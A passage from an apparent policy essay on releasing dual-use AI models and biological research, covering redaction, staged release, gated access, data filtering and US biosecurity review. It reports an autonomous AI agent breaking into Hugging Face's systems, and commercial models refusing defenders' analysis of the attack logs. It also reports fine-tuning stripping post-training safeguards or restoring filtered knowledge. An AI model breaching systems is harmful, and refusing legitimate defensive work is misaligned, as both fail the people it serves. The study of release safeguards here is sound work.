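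Control won in only 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse but in 38.2% of those with the most, a difference that is more informative than the totals. An abusive chat model appeals mainly to opportunists and offers defenders little, so Commey's reasoning gives weak support for releasing one. It gives much better support for releasing a model that helps people secure their own software.

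An incident in July 2026 put defenders in the position that Commey describes. An autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the records private. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an unreleased research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

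An open model helped Hugging Face, but a non-public one might also have worked. Commey suggests that a provider could give identified emergency responders special access, or that responders could keep a vetted, non-public model. The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can hinder defenders, but one case can't show how often this happens.

Commey's model assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, a weakness that matters for decisions about release. If the substitute is another company's open model, sophisticated attackers, opportunists and defenders all get it on the same day. Withholding the weights then delays all three groups by the same amount, and most of the supposed advantage to sophisticated attackers disappears.

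### "Someone else will release it"

Developers often defend a release by saying that a rival would soon publish something equivalent. The formula seems to support this argument, since a short T makes the marginal risk small. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the argument when deciding whether to publish. They propose asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

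There is a strong objection to the argument that releasing weights adds little harm when another company would soon publish anyway, which is that the prediction can make itself true. If five companies have equally dangerous models and each expects one of the others to publish within a month, each will calculate that its own release brings the harm forward by only a month, and all five will release. Had they all waited, the prediction would have been wrong. The calculation leaves out how one company's decision affects the others, which may look to it to decide what is normal.

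One objection to withholding weights is that some rivals won't follow any norm. Chinese companies have kept publishing strong open models whatever American companies decided. The objection is a good one when a rival's stronger model is already public, because withholding a weaker one then deprives the developer's own users of it and protects nobody. Shevlane and Dafoe go too far in asking researchers to disregard the argument that a publication adds little to what is already in print. Their concern about many small additions is a reason to also measure risk from a fixed baseline, but not to ignore what attackers already have.

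The reply is much weaker when the other model is only expected. The rival may release late, add better safeguards, or change its plans after seeing what others do. Even if it releases on time, the first developer is responsible for what people do with its model in the meantime, which came to $20,000 a month in the invented fraud example. A developer who relies on this argument should be able to name the rival model, say when it will appear, and explain why its own decision won't affect that.

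Developers of general models can often argue that a rival would soon have released a similar one, because many companies compete to build the most capable model. Few people who release a deliberately abusive model could argue this. When Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, which he trained on 4chan posts, no one else was known to be training such a model, although the archive of posts had been public for two years.

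## Redaction, staged release and gated access

A developer who thinks a full release would do too much harm can release less. Redaction withholds something people need to use or reproduce the work. Staged release puts out one version at a time, with pauses to look for harm. Gated access limits the release to applicants who identify themselves and accept conditions. A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it.

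### DialoGPT without its decoder

In November 2019 Microsoft researchers released DialoGPT, a model trained on 147 million Reddit conversations. They published the weights in three sizes, from 117 million to 762 million parameters, along with the code for collecting the data and training the model. They withheld the decoder, the code that turns the model's word probabilities into replies. On the project's code page, Microsoft said the model sometimes gave "moderately toxic/inappropriate responses" even with filtered training data. The team offered the official decoder and a live demo by invitation only while it worked on a decoder that would avoid such replies.

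The main page of Microsoft's *DialoGPT* project (2019) says that users must write their own decoder. It also says that a major motive for the release was to help others investigate offensive output and find remedies. Withholding the decoder worked against that motive, because anyone who wants to study a model's replies needs a decoder to produce them.

Outsiders soon wrote their own decoders for DialoGPT. The model has the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2, so code for running one works for the other. Hugging Face's staff wrote a basic decoder in ten lines. By 6 January 2020, Microsoft's code page listed several outside decoders, including one that ran as a chatbot on Telegram. In March, Microsoft added the models to Hugging Face's standard software library and told readers that they could chat with DialoGPT using several lines of code. Microsoft no longer maintains the code page, which still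 lists the official decoder as available by invitation only.

The redaction mainly distanced Microsoft from the model's replies. On the code page, the company disclaims responsibility for what other people's decoders produce. But the model's tendency to produce offensive replies came from Reddit and was present in the weights that Microsoft published. Even if the team had finished a safer decoder, it would have protected only the people who chose to use it.

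### The botulinum toxin sequence

A redaction in biology worked better. In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of the California Department of Public Health, reported in *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* finding what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin in bacteria from a baby with botulism. Existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it. They published the finding but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence, which scientists would normally put in a public database. By 2015 other researchers had found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The sequence was also public by then.

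Nobody could work out the toxin's sequence from general knowledge, the way a competent programmer could write a decoder. They would have needed the bacterium, which was rare. The redaction therefore gave researchers time to look for a treatment, while doctors could still learn from the paper that the toxin existed. It also made the discovery harder to check, and later work cast doubt on the claim that the toxin was a new type.

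### When withholding a part protects anyone

Withholding part of a work stops someone from misusing it only if replacing that part would take more resources (money, time and skill) than that person is willing to spend. Replacing DialoGPT's decoder would have taken perhaps an afternoon of programming, while replacing the toxin sequence would have required finding or stealing a rare bacterium.

Withholding part of a release protects people only while replacing that part is too difficult or expensive for everyone who might share the replacement, including those with good reasons to want it. DialoGPT was released without a decoder, but once someone had posted one, everyone else could download it. The programmers who wrote decoders presumably just wanted a working chatbot.

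Redaction can fail even when the withheld part is hard to reproduce, if honest users urgently need it too. The attempt to redact the H5N1 papers failed largely because nobody could get the details to the health agencies that needed them.

A developer might withhold some of the weights, which would be harder to replace than a decoder. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest stays on the developer's server. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion of a small model, and that nobody yet understands how the difficulty grows with size. The two machines also have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. A developer could also publish the weights in encrypted form and keep control of the inputs, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, fewer than the smallest DialoGPT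 has.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps during 2019, each with a larger model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the project, says that the pauses between releases gave the company time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) adds that OpenAI hoped to give society time to adapt.

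| Release in 2019 | Number of weights | What happened before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | AI organisations met to discuss publication norms |
| May | 355 million | Readers found GPT-2's news articles nearly as credible as real ones |
| August | 774 million | Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda |
| November | 1.5 billion | No further step |

While the public had only the smaller versions of GPT-2, OpenAI let four research organisations study the full model. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

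OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but a detector with 95% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the text it flags. Suppose a forum gets 10,000 posts a day, 100 of them written by GPT-2. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post would flag 95 of GPT-2's posts and 495 by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag all or nearly all of GPT-2's posts and about ten by people. OpenAI thought a detector would need at least that accuracy in practice.

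In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the model it had just released, could change its plan to publish the largest version. It kept to the plan, explaining in November that readers had given the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the August model's 6.72. The May model had scored 6.07, so the small increases over two releases added up to 0.84 points.

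OpenAI also said it finished the staged release to give the field a complete test case, even though other organisations had by then released larger models. The test showed that a developer can learn a lot in nine months, and it persuaded others, including Hugging Face and Grover's developers, to try the method. It is much weaker evidence of whether a developer would stop a release if the findings were bad.

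### Copying the last stage

Withholding the largest version of GPT-2 was already becoming less useful before OpenAI released it. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. Soon afterwards, two young researchers at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained and published their own version with 1.5 billion weights. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and two colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's delay strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate. The computing cost about $50,000, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. OpenAI published the original on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported. By then, anyone could already download the Brown version.

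Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026). In January 2026 Karpathy matched its test scores for about $73, in three hours on one machine, so the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a model that costs $43,000 to train would cost less than $1,000 to match in just over four years, even if its developer never releases anything.

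A leak can end a staged release early. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image model, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. It estimates that serious research on a model's effects on society takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

### Inkling and the state of society's defences

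Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was holding back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. It released those weights by the end of the month. Inkling has about a trillion weights and Inkling-Small has 276 billion, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. OpenAI had released smaller models before larger ones, but a smaller model isn't necessarily safer to release first, since more people can afford to run it.

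Thinking Machines Lab says that a developer should ask whether the world is ready for a model as well as whether the model is safe. Being ready means, for example, that organisations can patch their software early or catch an attack in progress. The company proposes to widen access in steps, which could include a monitored API, fine-tuning on its own servers and early access for vetted defenders. At each step it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Weights too risky to release today might become safe enough to release later because defences have improved.

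The company admits that, although defenders need capable models to prepare, each expansion of access under this plan lets in more people who might misuse them. The stages also have to be short enough that what defenders learn stays useful. A stage stops protecting anyone once rivals catch up, and open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

For Inkling, the company relied mostly on testing the model. It ran its own tests of dangerous knowledge, general misuse and harmful prompts in 17 languages, and fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous they could become. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, on subjects from self-harm to sabotage by the model. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Neither model was among the most capable, so the state of society's defences mattered less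 than it would for a stronger one. Axios reports that the company is already training more powerful successors. Society's readiness for those models will need a measure, such as the share of hospitals that install a patch within a week, because otherwise a company can declare the world ready for any model it wants to release.

### Who gets through a gate

The simplest gate is an application form, such as the one Meta used for OPT-175B. The developer's staff usually check the forms, and the easiest thing to check is whether the applicant works for a known institution. This favours established researchers over independent ones, although an applicant's employer provides little evidence of what they will do with the model.

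*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access. Otherwise, auditors may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. A board could also admit critics the developer would rather avoid, but someone would have to pay for the board, and the developer would have to accept its choices.

Developers often add a research licence that forbids, for example, selling a product or passing on the weights. OpenAI wrote a non-commercial agreement for sharing GPT-2 and published the text for others to reuse. A licence deters a university, which has a reputation and money to lose, but has little effect on an anonymous person who gets a copy from someone else without signing anything.

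The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with ten recipients and 96% with 668, the number of people who had received OPT-175B by late July 2022. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download them. Gated access to weights therefore works best with a few dozen recipients at most. Hugging Face couldn't find a way to gate GPT-4chan that it trusted.

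A developer can avoid handing out copies of a model by keeping the model on its own servers. Toby Shevlane called this approach structured access in 2022. The developer has to limit how people can use the model and stop them from getting around the limits by modifying or copying it, and both are much easier with a hosted model. The developer can also give people different levels of access, for example by letting vetted researchers fine-tune the model while the public can only chat with it. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend structured access and staged release, among other controls, to large developers.

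Structured access protects against leaks and misuse better than a request form or a licence, but researchers can examine the model's internals only if the developer builds a way to do it. For a research model that produces abusive text, such as GPT-4chan, a small hosted service for a few approved groups would probably have been enough. However, the developer has to keep paying for servers and checking applicants, while uploading the weights costs almost nothing.

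### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Besides controlling who has a model through staged release and gated access, developers can change what it learns by filtering its training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped any document that contained at least two words from a list of terms such as "pathogen". This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A less strict version used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage and kept nearly half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

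The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

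The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, while a few hundred steps can usually undo safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly defeated the added safeguards that the team tested for comparison, but it did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

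The barrier looks much lower when measured in dollars. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that a fine-tuning run of that length costs about $50 in rented computing. An attacker also needs the right documents and some skill, and may pay for several failed attempts. Filtering stops someone who can only strip a model's refusals, because the model lacks the underlying knowledge, but only until one skilled person restores that knowledge and shares the result.

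A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about biological threats. They point out that a person with a search engine could read the same passage without the model's help. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but a model might help more by combining many papers. Casper and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has directly tested whether a large model without knowledge of a subject can use search as well as a model with that knowledge. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics, stopped the models from using the passages. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

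The results also depend on how a developer filters the data. Casper and colleagues report that one form of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They also report that companies often don't disclose how much data they removed, which makes results hard to compare.

A filtered model can still use information supplied to it, which is helpful when the model is hosted. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect such a model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. Other researchers try to store the dangerous knowledge in a small, removable set of weights during training, so that a developer could give trusted users the full model and everyone else the reduced one.

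### Evo 2 and the protein models

Developers of specialised biological models have used filtering too. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA sequences, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 does poorly on tasks involving human viruses as a result. In a 2025 study led by James Black, some of the same researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human viruses. The model got better at predicting other human viruses, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the study could not show how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored.

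Maiwald and colleagues trained a protein model with and without viral proteins in its training data, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Removing the viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, especially the larger models, and hardly affected other tasks. Going from the smallest size to the largest improved predictions about mutations in viral proteins, but the filtered model improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered one.

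Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the ability. It took at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the original training, and under $80 of computing even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The tests measured skill with viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm. The cost estimate also excludes data collection, though most of the data is public.

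Maiwald and colleagues recognised that their result was an information hazard, since it shows how cheaply people can undo a safeguard. They published the paper but withheld the weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code. They state that the paper contains all the information needed to reproduce the results, so the redaction mainly delays people who lack the resources to train the models or write the code. This is a reasonable compromise, because developers who rely on filtering need to know that it is weak, and they can learn this without the restored models.

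### Tiers for pathogen data

If fine-tuning can cheaply undo a filter, the data for fine-tuning becomes the part worth withholding. Filtering removed ability mainly for the families of viruses that Maiwald and colleagues left out, and the models did not readily make up for it by learning from other families. An attacker would therefore need data on the particular family of interest. Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting new pathogen data into five tiers, with stricter controls for data that could teach a model more dangerous abilities. (Maiwald is an author of both papers.)

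| Tier | Kind of data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave, such as which hosts they infect | Verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist treatment | Approval of the intended use |
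| 4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses worse than natural ones | Screening in advance |

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that scientists classify their own data before collecting it and that a local committee check the classification by a fixed deadline. A new independent board of experts would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. They don't want the National Institutes of Health to run the system, because an agency that funds research may not be objective about its risks. The agency's committees for human genetic data can take months to decide, sometimes seem arbitrary and give applicants little chance to appeal, so the proposal guarantees a quick answer and an appeal to someone neutral.

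Small laboratories might not be able to afford the security that the upper tiers require, so the proposal calls for Congress to pay for a shared computing platform. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with federal grants. Restrictions would be lifted for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when health agencies need data fast. But the system would have a gap if other countries with major laboratories did not adopt similar rules, since data can cross borders in seconds.

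Bloomfield and colleagues suggest tracing leaks with hidden marks in the data and decoy records that raise an alarm when someone opens them, though they acknowledge that the marks are hard to preserve when people edit the data. For the top two tiers, they prefer to keep the data on a secure computer, to which researchers would send their code and from which they would receive only checked results. This amounts to structured access for data, and medical researchers in England already study health records this way.

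The proposal covers only new data, so it would not have stopped anyone from restoring the protein models, which required only public sequences. It would matter more for future measurements of how particular mutations change a virus, if models learn more from them than from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues assume they will, but note that some existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. They also expect the controls to make it safer to release other models openly, because attackers would lack the data to fine-tune them. A model trained on the most hazardous data could not be released openly, because its weights would have to stay inside the secure system where it was trained.

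## How dual-use biology came to be reviewed

The proposal for pathogen data includes local committees, a national board and fixed deadlines. The United States has tried similar arrangements, in various combinations, since the 1970s. Its rules have mattered in other countries too, because the US government paid for much of the disputed research. It has rewritten them every few years, usually after a scare.

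| Mechanism | Who reviews | When | Power | Over whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar and the NIH guidelines, 1975–76 | A committee at each institution | Before the experiment | Can refuse approval | Institutions with NIH money |
| Editors' statement, 2003 | Journal editors | After the work | Can ask for changes or reject | Authors who submit to those journals |
| NSABB, 2004 | Outside experts | When the government asks | Advice only | Nobody directly |
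| 2012 policy | Funding agencies | Before and during the project | Can alter a project or end its funding | Federally funded work on 15 agents |
| 2014 policy | A panel at each institution, with the funder | Before and during the project | Can require a plan to reduce the risk | Federally funded institutions that use the same agents |
| 2017 framework | A health department panel | Before funding | Advises the funder | Work expected to create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen |
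| 2024 policy | Institution and funder, plus a department panel for the riskiest work | Before and during the project | Can set conditions or refuse money | Federally funded work on a longer list of agents |
| 2026 policy | Scientist, institution, funder and one national body | Before and during the project | Bars money for some work, advises on the rest | Federally funded work with any biological agent |

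### Asilomar

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until someone had worked out how dangerous those experiments were. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead in laboratories whose precautions matched the risk, and that a few kinds of experiment should wait.

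The NIH turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. They require institutions to have a biosafety committee review such experiments, and the NIH still makes compliance a condition of its grants (NIH, 2026). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces the administrative burden on low-risk work.

The Asilomar meeting placed review before the experiment, when it can do the most good. But the organisers were concerned with accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda. The committees that grew out of the meeting check whether a microbe could escape or infect the staff. They had no duty to consider how a stranger could misuse the published result.

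### The editors' statement

Journals began to consider misuse after the anthrax letters of 2001 and the poliovirus paper of 2002. In February 2003, about thirty editors and scientists published a joint statement in *Science*, *Nature* and PNAS. They accepted that an editor would sometimes judge that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefit, and that the authors should then revise it or the journal should reject it.

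Editors rarely found such a paper. The American Society for Microbiology, which had begun screening before the statement, received about 14,000 manuscripts in 2002. It gave special attention to the 313 on the most dangerous agents and sent two of those for further review. Dangerous papers may be very rare, or editors may be unable to recognise them. An editor sees one finished manuscript and knows little about who might want to misuse it.

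Later attempts to help editors were modest. Between 2017 and 2019, some journals tried a reporting checklist with a box where authors could describe any dual-use oversight of their work. According to *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the box had no structure for recording how anyone had assessed the risk.

### The Fink report and the NSABB

A US National Research Council committee, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, wanted the review to happen earlier, before research began. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more contagious. It recommended that existing biosafety committees check proposed research for these, and that a new national board advise on the subject. In *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, Gillum,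 Knight and Vogel (2025) trace the later American policies to this report.

The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004 but did not require experiments to be reviewed before they began. So when Fouchier and Kawaoka began their bird flu experiments, no rule obliged anyone to ask whether the results could help an attacker. The board first saw the work as finished manuscripts, and it could only give advice.

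### Rules for 15 agents

The US government introduced advance review in March 2012, while the NSABB was reconsidering the bird flu papers. Funding agencies had to check their projects on 15 listed agents and toxins for work likely to have one of seven effects. If they couldn't reduce the risk enough, they could ask the researchers to leave details out of a paper, classify the work or withdraw funding.

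Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government issued two more documents in February 2013, a month after the flu researchers ended their pause. One contained draft rules for universities, which became final in September 2014. Scientists who worked with any of the 15 agents had to tell a review panel at their institution, and the panel and the funder then agreed on a plan to reduce the risk.

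The list made these rules easy to apply, since anyone can check whether a microbe is on it. But a list cannot include a virus that nobody has discovered yet, and this one also left out poliovirus, mousepox and horsepox. The rules would therefore have missed the work involved in three of the six disputes over publication.

### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

In 2014 workers at one US government laboratory mishandled anthrax, and others found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked scientists who already had grants to pause that work. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a new review framework.

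The framework covered pathogens that scientists had enhanced and that were likely to spread widely among people and make them very ill. The NIH or another funder referred a proposal to a panel of officials, who asked, among other things, whether there was a safer way to answer the same question. The funder then decided whether to fund the work.

The panel saw only the projects that funders sent it. In its first years it received a handful, including new flu work by Fouchier and Kawaoka. The NIH did not refer the bat coronavirus experiments it helped fund in Wuhan, because its staff judged that they did not meet the definition. The staff may have been right, but the agency that had chosen to fund the work also decided that nobody else needed to review it.

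The definition also left out viruses that were not highly virulent. Covid kills a small fraction of the people it infects, yet it caused a global disaster. In 2022 the NSABB proposed dropping the emphasis on high fatality, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times*. The board had begun these reforms in January 2020 but paused them so that its members could work on the pandemic, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2023).

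### The 2024 policy

In May 2024, the White House published new rules that merged the earlier policies, lengthened the list of agents and put pathogens that could cause a pandemic in a stricter tier. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), more experiments would need special review, though the rules were narrower than a 2023 proposal.

Outside experts mostly liked the policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had disputed the benefits of the bird flu studies, gave it an A minus and called it much clearer than the old guidance. He was disappointed that the government would not tell the public much about the risky projects it reviewed. An opinion article summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health described the policy as the "clearest set of rules in the world" for this kind of science.

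In October 2024 Gillum and colleagues met in Reno with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to discuss the text they would have to apply. The participants supported its goals but found it wordy, repetitive and vague. One said that people in their position "literally don't know how to apply this", and another feared that two institutions would read the same rules in opposite ways. The organisers had invited participants through professional networks, so the group may not have been typical, but virologists with less time to study the rules would probably find them confusing too.

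The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it by 2 September, and told agencies to suspend gain-of-function research that might be dangerous. The replacement came more than ten months late.

### The policy of July 2026

The seven outcomes in the policy of 20 July 2026 are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. Under the 2012 policy, an experiment likely to produce one of them got extra review if it used a listed agent. Under the new policy, such an experiment gets no federal money, whatever agent it uses, if it could also do significant harm to society. The ban extends to mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. It also covers bringing back extinct pathogens, so the government could no longer pay for a project like the 1918 influenza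 reconstruction.

Each application needs the scientist's written attestation and certification by an official at the institution. The independent national body that reviews possible cases normally aims to answer within 90 days, but agencies can ask for an answer within 30 days in an emergency or for work critical to national security. The body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which partly addresses Lipsitch's complaint about secrecy.

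The United States Government presents the policy as one clear standard that replaces several "complex and subjective policies". The Department of Health and Human Services applauded it in *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* (2026), and the NIH's director welcomed the first explicit prohibition on such work in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Both agencies have to carry out the policy, so their praise is little evidence that it will work.

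Critics of the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research mostly object to how much useful research it might stop. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease (Reardon, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Other specialists told Infection Control Today that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks (*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026). Allen Segal, of the American Society for Microbiology, told CIDRAP that the government should spend money on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting the research.

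The suspension that began in 2025 gives some idea of the harm to research. It stopped 40 projects, about half on tuberculosis, according to a report on a Chinese news site, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause the next pandemic. Agencies also halted some antibody studies that had no direct connection with a pathogen.

These projects remain on hold until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for creating the body and 17 November for issuing guidance to institutions, although another clause allows departments until January 2027. It is unclear whether the agencies met the first two deadlines. In late September, two biosafety specialists, David Gillum and Rebecca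 Moritz, were still collecting comments on a white paper about how to write the guidance, according to Pandora Report's *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Legacy, US Dual-Use Oversight & WHO Biorisk Education* (2026).

### What the policy asks of journals

Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for manuscripts that may describe dangerous gain-of-function research. Under this wording, a journal can consider the idea, reject it, and still comply. Authors have to describe their precautions in a cover letter only if the journal tells them to. The government has limited means to demand more because it funds scientists, not journals, and many journals are based abroad.

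The government policy has more influence over authors than journals do. A project reviewed by the national body runs under a risk plan, which the scientist accepts as a condition of the grant. The plan can include warning a publisher before submission and limiting how the team shares information. Research institutions must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, a duty that no journal has. The government says the policy is not intended to stop anyone from publishing basic or applied research, but a cautious university lawyer may read the national security clause more broadly.

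Moving the negotiation to the start of a project is an improvement on 2011, when officials tried to decide within a few months who should see the bird flu methods. An agency and a scientist can now agree in advance which details to share and with whom. However, the policy does not create a place to keep the restricted details, which the agency still needs.

### The computational exemption

The policy's exemption for purely computational research explicitly covers developing models and software and using them to design new forms of biological agents. A federally funded team may therefore design a more contagious virus on a computer, unless the project involves a foreign party of concern. The ban applies if the team then asks for money to make the virus.

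There is a reasonable case for drawing the line between designing a virus and building one. A design can't infect anyone, many designs would not work, and the same software helps people develop vaccines. Reviewers would also struggle to say in advance which programs are dangerous. But a laboratory that is abroad or privately funded could use a published design to build a virus that its American designers were not allowed to build.

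The exemption is somewhat inconsistent with the rest of the policy, which counts information hazards among the harms that can make research dangerous. Information from an experiment with a microbe can therefore help put that experiment under the ban, while similar information from a computer is exempt. An institution's duty to protect national security might still apply to a computer-generated design or to a model that produces one, but the policy has no procedure for reviewing either.

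Officials have known about this gap for some time. In 2022, the NSABB discussed software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster, according to Zimmer and Mueller. The opinion article that praised the 2024 policy also called for rules on AI tools that make it easier to create toxins and designer microbes. The 2026 policy responds with an interagency group to monitor developments. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with an outright ban on using AI in hazardous projects. The group could recommend rules later, but it has no power to delay a release in the meantime.

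### Screening 52,713 preprints

A biologist can avoid journal review by posting a preprint, a paper that goes online before peer review. Sharma and colleagues tried to measure how much sensitive material gets out this way. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, the main preprint site for biology. They searched these for keywords related to dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy, and found matches in 2,361, or 4.5%.

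They then gave the 1,000 most recent of these preprints to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which scored each from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Twelve came from the 2024 US policy, and the team devised the other five, which cover details such as production methods. The model scored every abstract three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The team flagged the 232 preprints (23.2%) whose average score reached 3 on any criterion. If the rate was the same for the older preprints, about 550 would qualify, roughly 1% of the whole collection.

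The model's scores did at least depend on subject matter. Papers the keyword search had selected averaged 1.16, while those it had passed over averaged 0.02. But when a second model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the selected papers, they averaged only 0.19, so the share of flagged papers probably depends heavily on which model does the scoring. GPT-4.1 was also not very consistent between runs. Its agreement ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80 across the criteria, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.80 before relying on such scores. The paper also gives some criteria different names in different places, which makes the breakdown by type of risk hard to use.

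Sharma and colleagues did not read the methods sections, where any recipe would be, and no expert panel checked the scores on a large scale. The study is therefore a rough count of abstracts that touch on sensitive subjects, and many of the papers are surely harmless. For example, the system flagged a paper on how bat coronaviruses spread to other species, which health agencies need to know.

In 2002, the American Society for Microbiology's journals referred two of 313 sensitive manuscripts for further review, while GPT-4.1 flagged nearly a quarter of a comparable group. The editors were judging whether a paper might be too dangerous to publish, whereas the model was used to check whether an abstract mentioned certain things in enough detail. A preprint site could use a model as a first filter, but someone would then have to read several hundred papers to find the few of real concern.

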